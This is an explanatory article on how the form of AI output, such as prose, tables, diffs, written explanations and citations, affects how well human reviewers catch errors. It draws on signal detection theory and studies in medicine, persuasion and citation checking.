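# How the form of an AI output changes how hard it is to oversee

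## What a reviewer does, and how error detection is measured

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people monitor an AI system's work and step in when something is wrong. The European Union's AI Act requires it in high-risk uses. In everyday work, this is usually the job of one person, the reviewer, who receives an output and must accept, correct or reject it. The output may be a written summary, a table, a change to a program, a mathematical proof or a record of the steps that an AI agent took. These are different forms, or ways of expressing and laying out a result, as distinct from its content. A reviewer who would find a mistake in one form may miss the same mistake in another.

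### One mistake in three forms

Suppose a company asks an AI system to copy the payment terms from twelve new supplier contracts into its billing file. The contract with one supplier, Harrow, allows 45 days. The AI system enters 54. It could report the work in a paragraph:

> All twelve suppliers now have the payment terms in their new contracts. Nine moved from 30 days to 60, while Harrow moved to 54, Lindell to 40 and Voss to 35.

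It could also give a table with a row for each supplier, of which these are three:

| Supplier | Old term (days) | New term (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Harrow | 30 | 54 |
| Lindell | 30 | 40 |
| Voss | 30 | 35 |

Or the reviewer could look at a diff, a display of the exact lines removed from a file and added to it:

```
- harrow: 30
+ harrow: 54
```

A reviewer given the paragraph has to work out what it claims before opening the contracts. It makes twelve claims, nine of them in half a sentence that gives no names, and the reviewer has to pair three suppliers with three numbers because the paragraph links them only with "respectively". The table already pairs them, so the reviewer can check the rows in order. The diff comes from comparing two versions of the file, so it does not depend on the AI system's account. If the paragraph gave Harrow 45 days and the file had 54, the diff would reveal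 the discrepancy. But the diff would omit a supplier whose terms should have changed and did not.

None of the three contains the contract, so a reviewer can't tell by rereading whether a term of 54 days should be 45. Adding a fourth column to the table that quotes the relevant clause of each contract would let the reviewer check each term within its row instead of searching the contract, provided the quotation is accurate.

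Form can therefore change where the evidence is, how much work it takes to compare a claim with it, and how confident the reader feels. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar division in its framework for overseeing AI, between whether the people in charge have the right information, whether they notice the relevant cues in it, and whether they interpret those cues correctly. Confidence needs separate treatment because it can change even when the evidence does not. The paragraph's opening sentence asserts what the reviewer is supposed to check, and a reader who finds it reassuring may never open a contract.

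### Counting what the reviewer catches

A reviewer who can only approve or reject faces four possible outcomes.

| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|
| Output is wrong | Detection | False acceptance |
| Output is correct | False alarm | Correct approval |

The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects. The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects. Some papers count approval as the positive result and call a false acceptance a "false positive", so it helps to check how each study defines the term. Checking burden is the time, effort and expertise needed to judge an output.

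Suppose 20 of 100 outputs are wrong, and a reviewer rejects 10% of the correct ones, or 8, and approves the other 72. If the detection rate is 70%, 6 wrong outputs get through, so 6 of the 78 approved outputs are wrong, or 7.7%. If the detection rate is 40%, 12 wrong outputs get through, and the share of approved outputs that are wrong almost doubles, to 12 of 84, or 14.3%.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is a poor measure of error detection. A reviewer who approves everything is right about the 80 correct outputs and scores 80% without detecting any errors. The reviewer with the 40% detection rate also scores 80%, by rejecting 8 wrong outputs and approving 72 correct ones.

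The share of outputs that are wrong also matters. If only 2 outputs in 100 were wrong, the same reviewer, with 70% detection and 10% false alarms, would on average reject about 10 correct outputs and 1.4 wrong ones per 100. Most rejections would then be mistakes, which gives the reviewer good reason to stop rejecting outputs.

### Sensitivity and response bias

A reviewer can have a high detection rate because they are good at telling wrong outputs from correct ones, or only because they reject a lot of outputs. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes the underlying model, in which each output gives the reviewer an impression of how wrong it is. Wrong outputs seem worse on average than correct ones, but the two ranges overlap. The reviewer sets a threshold, called the criterion, and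 rejects any output that seems wrong enough to exceed it.

Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the averages of the two ranges in standard deviations:

d' = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve: z(50%) is 0, z(70%) is 0.524 and z(10%) is −1.282. A d' of 0 means that the reviewer cannot tell wrong outputs from correct ones at all. Response bias, the general readiness to accept or reject, has its own measure:

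c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Rejection counts as the "yes" response, so a reviewer with a positive c leans towards approving and one with a negative c leans towards rejecting. The table gives both measures for reviewers A, B and D, described above, and for C, who is as able as A but more suspicious.

| Reviewer | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Wrong among approved | Accuracy | d' | c |
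|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 10% | 6 of 78 (7.7%) | 86% | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| B | 40% | 10% | 12 of 84 (14.3%) | 80% | 1.03 | 0.77 |
| C | 90% | 30% | 2 of 58 (3.4%) | 74% | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| D, who approves everything | 0% | 0% | 20 of 100 (20%) | 80% | 0 | undefined |

C has the lowest accuracy in the table but lets the fewest errors through. It stops 4 more wrong outputs than A and rejects 16 more correct ones, so it is the better reviewer if a missed error does more than four times the harm of a false alarm. The formula can't be used for D because z(0) is minus infinity. D's zero in the table is the value most researchers assume in such cases, according to Stanislaw and Todorov.

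d' is a pure measure of sensitivity only if both ranges follow a normal curve with the same spread, and plain approve-or-reject decisions can't show whether they do. Separating sensitivity from response bias is still useful in practice. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of a factory inspector who finds fewer faulty items as the shift goes on. The usual cause is a change in response bias, and the remedies based on this finding would not work if the inspector had instead become worse at telling faulty items from good ones.

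Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied this view to people looking for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. Later experiments found that how AI advice is presented can shift the criterion while sensitivity stays about the same. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone. Others saw a simulated AI system's recommendation by itself, with an explanation, or with a tool for exploring alternatives. The recommendations were right 70% of the time. A final group could explore the evidence but got no recommendation.

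The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or in sensitivity (d'). But the groups that saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. Their threshold (c) was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than that of people working alone, and the drop was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation. The group that had help but saw no recommendation kept roughly the unaided threshold but took longer, at 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 for the group that saw only a recommendation. Knowing more about the task was associated with higher sensitivity but not with a different threshold. The participants were lay people doing word puzzles, and c measured their readiness to see a theme, which is not quite the same as readiness to approve an AI system's answer.

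AI systems that review other AI systems can shift the other way, toward rejecting correct work. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave five language models 19 restaurant recommendations to audit, each in a correct version and in a version that broke one of the customer's requirements. The models were always shown the evidence against the bad choice. The researchers varied the accompanying account of the work, from nothing to a long list of claimed checks. Across 4,551 judgments, the models caught almost every error, whatever the account. But false alarms rose from 39% to 60% and accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70, while d' showed no decline. The rise in false alarms was mostly in the three open-weight models and was small in the two Claude models.

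The same experiment also varied how easily the models could connect evidence with claims. Labeling each review excerpt with the name of the restaurant it described cut the odds of a false alarm by about two thirds, whereas giving a longer account of diligence made the models' decisions worse. Chen and colleagues calculate that the longer account would be worthwhile only if a missed error were about fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm. The models could always see the evidence that disproved a false claim, so the experiment doesn't show how they would handle errors that are hard to find.

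### When checking is cheaper than producing

Much of the hope for human oversight rests on the idea that checking an answer is easier than finding it. A completed sudoku takes a minute to check and perhaps half an hour to solve, because the solver has to search many possibilities while the checker looks at only one. Computer scientists formally define an ideal check as one that accepts correct answers and rejects all wrong ones.

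Professional work shows a similar but narrower gap. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on real professional tasks, compares how long an expert needs to do a task with how long an expert needs to assess a model's attempt. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) restates the averages as 404 minutes and 109 minutes. Lijo calculates that an expert who reviews every output can work at most 3.6 times faster with GPT-5, even if nothing needs fixing. The measured speedup was between 1.12 and 1.39 times once the work that experts must redo was included. The 109 minutes is an estimate of how long graders took to judge quality, and finding every error could take longer.

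The advantage shrinks or disappears when the reviewer has to rebuild the reasoning behind an output. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that reviewing someone else's 200-line script takes more concentration than writing it, because the reader must reconstruct the author's logic before judging it. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) describes the same problem in scientific papers, where a reader has to identify the central claims, locate the evidence for each, recover unstated assumptions, test whether the evidence supports the claims, judge the methods and keep track of the limitations. Prose arranges all this to suit a narrative and leaves many of the connections unrecorded, so every new reader has to reconstruct them. Neither paper measures this effort, but the argument explains why form should matter, since a layout that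 records the connections spares the reviewer from reconstructing them.

Rejecting an output also often takes less work than approving it. A reviewer can reject a sudoku after finding one broken rule, but has to check every row, column and box to approve it. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) gives examples from science. A wrong sign can immediately rule out a physics answer, whereas a candidate stretch of DNA may meet several conditions that are easy to check and fail only under a longer scan. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a similar increase in effort, in which early checks find the obvious errors and deeper ones require recomputing results, consulting outside sources or calling in an expert.

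In extreme cases, checking an output costs more than producing it. *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had language models write false news articles and used AI agents to fact-check them. Checking an article cost between 3 and 169 times as much as generating it. The articles were deliberate fabrications, so the ratio does not carry over to honest work, but it shows how much more checking can cost when a text is cheap to write and its evidence is scattered or inaccessible.

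Lijo also gives a formula relating review time to the chance of finding an error. If an error is present and takes κ minutes to find on average, a reviewer who checks for V minutes finds it with probability 1 − e^(−V/κ). If κ is 5 minutes, a reviewer needs 6 minutes for a 70% chance of finding the error, 15 for 95% and 23 for 99%. A form of output that halved κ would halve these times.

In this model, a sensible reviewer stops checking when more checking would take more time than it saves. If a missed error takes c minutes to deal with later (this c is unrelated to response bias) and an error caught in time takes R minutes to repair, the share of outputs that go out with an error is κ/(c − R). With κ = 5, c = 600 and R = 10, that is about 0.85%. The AI system's own error rate does not appear in the formula, so a more accurate system would save the reviewer time but would not reduce errors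 in the finished work until its error rate fell below 0.85% and checking stopped being worthwhile. Making outputs easier to check would reduce those errors straight away. The result assumes at most one important error per output and a steady chance of finding it, and Lijo reports that it changes under other assumptions.

In this model, misplaced confidence lets errors through because the reviewer checks less. Lijo tested this by having an AI reviewer check briefs that each contained nine figures. When told the error rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief than when told the true rate, and it missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs rather than none. The test used one AI model under stated costs, so the effect may differ in size for people.

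### How people check in everyday use

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, is the main survey of ordinary checking. It covered a representative sample of 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Seventy percent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. An open question asked whether, why and how people check its output, and 890 people gave usable answers. Of these, 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always do, and 24% said they check rarely or never.

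The most common method, mentioned by 25%, was to compare the result with other sources, often using a search engine. People checked because they had seen mistakes before, or because the result was for work and an error would embarrass them. Those who did not check said the task was unimportant, that they trusted the tool, or that checking defeated the purpose of using something quick. All of this is self-reported, and nobody observed the checking or measured how many errors people caught.

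There is some reason to expect a gap between checking AI output and catching its errors. In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), 91.6% of university students endorsed verifying AI output, yet they reported less improvement in judging whether an output was accurate. Time also limits how thoroughly reviewers can check. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system's grading of 82 student answers. Many tried to check every answer, which would leave about 15 seconds for each, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

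A common shortcut is to check only what looks wrong. In a survey by Kelley and colleagues, 11% of respondents said they check when a result seems suspicious, absurd or at odds with what they already know. Kelley and colleagues point out that this can lead people to skip the check when errors are hard to spot. Harrow's figure of 54 days, for example, would go unchecked because it doesn't look wrong.

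## Fluent prose: why readers accept wrong answers that are well explained

An explanation can make the Harrow error even harder to notice. Suppose the AI system reports that Harrow moved to 54 days because its new contract counts from delivery instead of from the invoice. The reviewer now has a reason for the odd figure, written as confidently as the correct entries. The explanation adds no evidence, because a language model can write an equally smooth one for 45 days. But it is easy to read, which makes it feel true. It also accounts for the figure and leaves out the contract clause that would contradict it, so opening the contract seems unnecessary.

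### Why easy reading feels like truth

Fluency is how easily a reader takes in a text, whether or not the text is true. Early evidence that it affects belief came from an experiment on repetition. In *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) had students rate the truth of plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. Ratings rose for the statements that were repeated each time, whether true or false, but not for the new ones. One explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to take in, and readers mistake this ease for a sign of truth.

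*Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999) tested that explanation without repeating any statements. Participants saw statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white background, in colors that were easy or hard to read. They judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as chance, and the easy-to-read ones true more often. Wording can have a similar effect. *Birds of a Feather Conjoin Flawlessly (?)* (McGlone and Tofighbakhsh, 2000) compared rhyming sayings with non-rhyming versions that had the same meaning. Readers rated the rhyming versions as more accurate, though the advantage shrank when the researchers told them to separate what a saying means from how it sounds.

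Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*, found that these effects persist when people know the subject and so have more to go on than they do when judging obscure facts or loose generalizations. Repetition made false statements more believable even to participants who gave the correct answer on a separate test.

If people are less critical of text that is easy to read, making it harder to read might make them more careful. In *Overcoming Intuition* (2007), Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues gave 40 students three short problems whose obvious answers are wrong. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Among students who read the problems in clear type, 90% got at least one wrong, compared with 35% of those who read them in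 small gray italics.

The result suggested an easy way to make reviewers think harder, but it did not replicate. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled the original data with 16 attempts to repeat the experiment, covering more than 7,000 people. Hard-to-read type slowed readers slightly but had no effect on how many problems they solved, so making an AI system's output unpleasant to read is unlikely to help anyone find its mistakes. The finding about ease and belief is a separate claim, which these data don't undermine.

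### How a story stands in for evidence

People judging a complicated case tend to arrange the evidence into a story, and they favor the side whose story is easier to construct. Pennington and Hastie (1988), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, gave mock jurors in a murder trial the same evidence but varied whether each side's evidence followed the order of events or the order in which witnesses might testify. When only the prosecution's evidence followed the order of events, 78% of jurors voted to convict, compared with 31% when only the defense's did.

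Readers can also fail to allow for what a story leaves out. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-Sided Evidence*, had people read about legal disputes and predict how a jury would vote. Those who read only one side's arguments leaned toward that side, although they knew that the other side's were missing. They were also more confident than people who had read both sides, and generally less accurate. A one-sided account has fewer conflicting details, which seems to make readers more likely to believe it.

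An AI system's explanation of its own answer is usually one-sided. It presents the facts that fit the answer in a sensible order and tends to leave out those that don't.

### Skin diagnosis by lay people and physicians

Dermatology offers a direct test because researchers can vary the explanation while keeping the photograph and the AI system's answer the same. In the preprint *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; main experiments published in *Nature Medicine*, August 2026), 623 lay people judged whether moles were harmless or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the AI system was right about ten of them. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence level. Some people also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from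 a language model.

The table shows how each form changed people's accuracy compared with judging alone, in percentage points.

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Prediction and heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Prediction and similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Prediction and written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

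The written explanation raised average accuracy the most, but it also lowered accuracy the most when the AI was wrong. Compared with the bare prediction, it added 4.8 points on the cases the AI got right and subtracted a further 6.5 on the cases it got wrong. If those effects stayed constant, written explanations would produce higher average accuracy than bare predictions whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. An organization that looked only at average accuracy would therefore choose the form that made its reviewers worst at catching errors.

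The misleading explanations rarely invented anything and more often applied real medical criteria to features that were ambiguous or only partly present. In one case, the AI system mistook a harmless but irregular mole for melanoma, and the explanation pointed out that the mole's two halves did not match. A lay reader could see some asymmetry in the photograph but had no way to know that this did not settle the diagnosis. When the AI was right, people trusted written explanations more than heat maps or similar images, and the difference was clearest for explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor.

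The 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the disease in each photograph. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, MIT's account of the published paper, reports that they did best with the prediction alone and that written explanations helped them least. Their accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, even when it gave a convincing rationale, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Columbia DBMI, the department of lead author Orson Xu. Xu suggests that a physician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the explanation against it, whereas a lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion.

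But in the preprint, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so following every wrong prediction could have lowered their accuracy by only about that much. Their steady score is therefore weak evidence that they recognized bad advice. The 8.1-point gap between written explanations and bare predictions was also not statistically significant.

The researchers also gave the task to 320 medical students, which provides a more informative comparison. A larger share of the students than of the physicians were fully deferential, meaning they answered correctly only when the AI did. Physicians also became more deferential when they saw the AI's output before forming their own view. With written explanations, seeing the output first raised the share of fully deferential physicians by 19 percentage points.

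### Explanations that strengthen right and wrong advice alike

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an explanation sways a reader who already has an opinion. In the study, 257 medical students each saw 15 cases with five drugs to choose from. They divided 100 percentage points among the drugs, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then divided the points again. The advice was right about 73% of the time. An explanation raised the share on the correct drug from 87.4% to 93.7% when the advice was right, but lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4% when the advice was wrong.

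Khanna and colleagues model an explanation as extra weight on the advice. If the AI system is right 73% of the time and spreads its errors evenly across the four wrong drugs, it recommends each of them 6.75% of the time. A student who knows this should multiply the odds on the recommended drug by 73/6.75, or about 10.8. An explanation multiplies the odds again, by e^(λq), where q is how good the explanation seems and λ is how easily the student is swayed. If a student initially gave the recommended drug a 10% chance of being right, the advice alone should raise that to about 55%, and an explanation that doubled the odds would raise it to 71%.

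The calculation is the same whether the drug is right or wrong, because in the model explanations are equally convincing in both cases. Khanna and colleagues argue that this distinguishes language models from people, whose hesitation and hedging often reveal a weak argument. The students behaved as though the advice was more reliable than it was. When the advice was wrong, students who saw explanations shifted their points as if the AI system were right 79% of the time, compared with 76% for those who did not.

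Explanations did the most harm to students who had started with the right answer. When the AI contradicted them, they left an average of 35.7% on the correct drug if it gave no explanation and 21.3% if it gave one. Explanations helped most when the student was wrong and the AI was right, raising the share on the correct drug from 74.6% to 88.4%. Stating the AI's uncertainty did not prevent the harm. When its advice was wrong, explanations led to a loss of 6.6 points if it gave its top two choices with probabilities and 3.1 points if it gave a single recommendation. Only the larger loss was statistically significant.

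Explanations don't need persuasive language to have this effect. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict from a table of facts whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned more than a set amount. Everyone could see the table and GPT-4o's prediction, and got feedback after every decision. Some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Accuracy was much the same in every group. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone, and explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. The extreme style increased reliance less, perhaps because readers found it unconvincing.

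The same thing happened in real work. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions on whether to pass or reject 48 entries to a health innovation competition. They worked alone, with GPT-4's recommendations, or with recommendations and written reasons. Evaluators made better decisions with either kind of AI help than alone. Adding written reasons made them more likely to follow the recommendations but did not improve their decisions further. They agreed more often when the reasons were more persuasive and consistent. There were also signs that written reasons led evaluators to reject promising but unconventional ideas.

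*The Narrative AI Advantage*, an earlier working paper on this experiment, reports that for subjective criteria, people followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave reasons. For objective criteria, which an evaluator could check against the application, the reasons had no significant effect on how often people followed the AI.

### The radiology experiment

One experiment seems to contradict these results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each, with a short description and at least one scan per case. A control group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's advice as a standard answer of about 63 words, a step-by-step explanation of about 189 words, or a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons for each. Radiologists with the step-by-step explanation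 were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more than those with the standard answer. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the AI's errors.

However, the advice itself was also better. GPT-4 was right in 80% of the 20 cases when asked to reason step by step, compared with 75% for the standard answer, a difference of one correct diagnosis. If the radiologists would otherwise always have missed that case, and 90% of them now got it right, it would add 4.5 points, more than half of the 7.2-point advantage.

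Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. The step-by-step format still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct. But format had no significant effect when they analyzed only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong. They point out that this analysis leaves out the cases where AI support made the most difference.

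How often radiologists followed wrong advice is a more direct measure of oversight. When the diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, they followed the advice 30.4% of the time in the step-by-step format and 30.6% in the standard one, so the longer explanation did not help them catch errors. It did make them more likely to accept correct diagnoses. When the diagnosis was right but the explanation contained a mistake, 94.0% accepted the diagnosis in the step-by-step format, compared with 81.2% in the standard one. This raises accuracy, but it suggests that they were not checking the reasoning closely.

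Radiologists did worst on wrong advice when it came as a list of five diagnoses. When the first diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, they followed that diagnosis 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop thinking of other possibilities. They draw on an experiment in *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978), in which people looked at a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. When the researchers removed whole branches, people greatly underestimated how much was missing.

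### Expertise and access to the evidence

The findings therefore conflict less than they seem to. Longer explanations made lay people and medical students accept more wrong advice, while radiologists accepted about as much as they did with short answers. The radiologists' expertise is an obvious explanation, and the dermatology experiments give it some support, since medical students deferred more than physicians on the same task and people who knew more about skin disease deferred less.

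Specialists can also benefit from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with AI predictions alone and 82.7% when the predictions came with explanations. With explanations, 34 improved and 20 got worse. An earlier experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that explanations made dermatologists more confident and more trusting of the system, which can happen even when the system is wrong.

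Other results suggest that expertise is not the full explanation. In the innovation competition, written reasons affected experts and non-experts alike, although "expert" there meant someone affiliated with the organization that ran it. Among Khanna's medical students, wrong explanations did the most harm to those who had known the right answer.

Everyone had access to the evidence, so access can't explain the difference by itself. The lay people could see the mole, Marusich's participants had the table, and the medical students had the patient's details. But readers differed in whether they could use the evidence to settle the question. A radiologist can compare an explanation with the scan, but a lay person can't check an explanation against a mole in the same way, and nobody can tell for certain from a table of background facts whether a student will pass. The contrast between objective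 and subjective criteria in the innovation competition fits this account, but none of these experiments varied expertise, access and format together.

Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. This should reduce deference, but the medical students had all recorded their own answers first, and wrong explanations still drew them away from correct ones. Committing first may also make the AI's suggestions less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic software's suggestions improved accuracy when they came before the doctor had formed a hypothesis, but did little good afterwards. In the dermatology experiments, the order made no significant difference to final accuracy.

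### Errors that clinicians miss in AI-drafted text

Reviewing a drafted message or clinical note is harder than judging a single recommendation, because any sentence could be wrong and nothing on the page shows that one is missing. In a study by Biro and colleagues (2025), 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained planted errors, and edited them before sending. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's digest for clinicians, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. At least 13 of the 20 missed each faulty draft and only one physician dealt with all four, yet 90% called the drafts trustworthy.

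Clinicians are more cautious in live use. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in pilot projects adopted few AI drafts and edited nearly all of those before sending them. Clinicians who edit a draft have read it, but they may still have missed its errors.

Biro's physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, between a quarter and a third of each, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). Yet omissions ought to be the hardest errors to find. *For the record*, a review of AI tools that write clinical notes from conversations, argues that spotting one means recognizing what is absent instead of correcting what is present. *LLM Judges* also reports rates from other studies. Clinicians with the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions, and twelve radiologists found an average of 61.8% of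 missing words in reports where the surrounding text revealed the gap. The tasks differ too much for a strict ranking, but readers did better when they had something to compare the text with.

AI summaries leave out important information often enough to matter. In *OmitEHR* (2026), software flagged possible omissions in 25 AI-written hospital summaries, and two clinicians both confirmed at least one meaningful omission in 24 of them. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected 147 sets of comments from ten physicians using a summary tool. Their feedback was mostly positive, but the inaccuracies they reported more often involved missing or confusing information than invented information. One summary described a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe" when it was "moderate" in the record. The error reads naturally, so a reader can find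 it only by checking the record.

The measured rate of omissions depends partly on how they are counted. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that Asgari and colleagues evaluated 12,999 sentences and found an omission rate of 3.45% and a hallucination rate of 1.47%. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) used two AI models to check candidate errors in 565 notes from three commercial products. Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors they found, against 54% to 86% in other published audits, and they argue that differences in method alone could produce a spread that wide. After they excluded invented identities and dates, which a patient record would have prevented, 24.8% of the notes still had an important error.

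Human review can work well on other kinds of text. *For the record* cites a study of notes produced by speech recognition, in which review cut the rate of clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. These errors may be easier to catch than a language model's, because a misheard word often leaves a sentence that makes no sense, whereas a language model's wrong word usually fits.

### Persuasiveness and accuracy

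How convincing an answer seems is not a reliable guide to its accuracy. In the largest test, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 76,977 people talked with 19 language models about 707 political issues, then checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Additional training made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and changes to their instructions up to 27%. Where these methods made a model more persuasive, they also systematically made its claims less accurate.

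The participants were forming political opinions, so the experiments don't measure how many errors a reviewer would miss. They do help explain why Marusich's extremely persuasive style had so little effect. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the successful methods relied more on the models' ability to find and use information quickly than on tailoring the message to the person. Training on human ratings may have a similar effect if raters reward what convinces them. A reviewer needs more time to check an answer packed with specific facts than a vague one, but may feel less need to check it, particularly if it comes with citations.

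## Citations, headings and polish as misleading signs of quality

A citation can make an output much easier to check. If the AI system writes "Harrow moved to 54 days (contract, clause 7.2)", the reviewer can open the contract at clause 7.2 and see that the term is 45 days. But a reviewer who never opens the contract may still take the citation as a sign that the figure is sound. Headings and bold type help readers find their way around a long answer, but they also make it look careful. Readers often reward these features without using them to check anything.

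### From a citation to a checked claim

*Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026) points out that every reference implies that its source exists and supports the claim. To rely on a reference, a reader needs to know that the source exists, open it, find the claim in it and judge whether the source is reliable. Which errors get through depends on which step the reader skips.

An unchecked citation may refer to a source that doesn't exist. *GhostCite* (2026) describes a paper at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, that cites "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection" by Alex Brown and James Wilson. No major database lists such an article. Partly invented citations are harder to spot. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, found a reference with a real title and the right conference, but the listed authors were prominent researchers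 in the field who hadn't written the paper. A reader who searched for the title would find it and might not check the authors.

Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, also missed a fake reference, according to an interview with 林 (2026) in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*. Topaz had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and, knowing that chatbots invent references, then checked every one. The journal's editor questioned a reference that the chatbot had made up.

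Most readers don't open the source. In an experiment by Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, people could see a citation's web address by hovering over it, but they did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations (9.8%). Readers who don't check the address won't notice even a link to a page on a different subject.

A cited source may be on the right subject but not contain the claim. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined AI answers with irrelevant citations and found some sources that were only loosely related and some claims that went slightly beyond what the source said. To catch claims that go too far, a reader has to compare their wording closely with the source, which is harder when the reference list is long. *Against Moral Panic and Citation Fiction* proposes that authors give journals a short note explaining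 how their sources support a few key claims, so that reviewers have a manageable amount to check.

Finally, a source can contain the claim and still be wrong, and a citation to it would look the same as a citation to a correct source. The Harrow contract might be an early draft, for example, or a later amendment might have replaced clause 7.2.

### Sources and explanations tested separately

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 308 people each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers. A fictional AI system called Theta suggested an answer to each question and was wrong half the time. Its answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. Participants could open the sources but were asked not to search the web.

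The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the AI system.

| What came with the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When nothing was added to the answers, people agreed more often with wrong ones than with right ones. This is because Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible.

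Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. Signal detection theory separates how well people told right answers from wrong ones (d', where 0 is chance) from how reluctant they were to reject an answer (c). If disagreeing with the AI counts as rejection, the averages in the table give a d' of −0.33 with nothing added, −0.17 with an explanation and 0.15 with sources. The threshold c rises from 0.61 to 0.86 with an explanation but falls slightly, to 0.55, with sources. Explanations therefore mainly made people readier to accept an answer, while sources helped them tell right answers from wrong ones, though they still did little better than chance.

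Most people (189 of the 308) never opened a source. When the AI was wrong, people answered correctly only 37.0% of the time even when they opened a source, compared with 24.2% when they didn't and 19.5% when there were no sources. People chose whether to open a source, so the gap may partly reflect differences between those who did and those who didn't.

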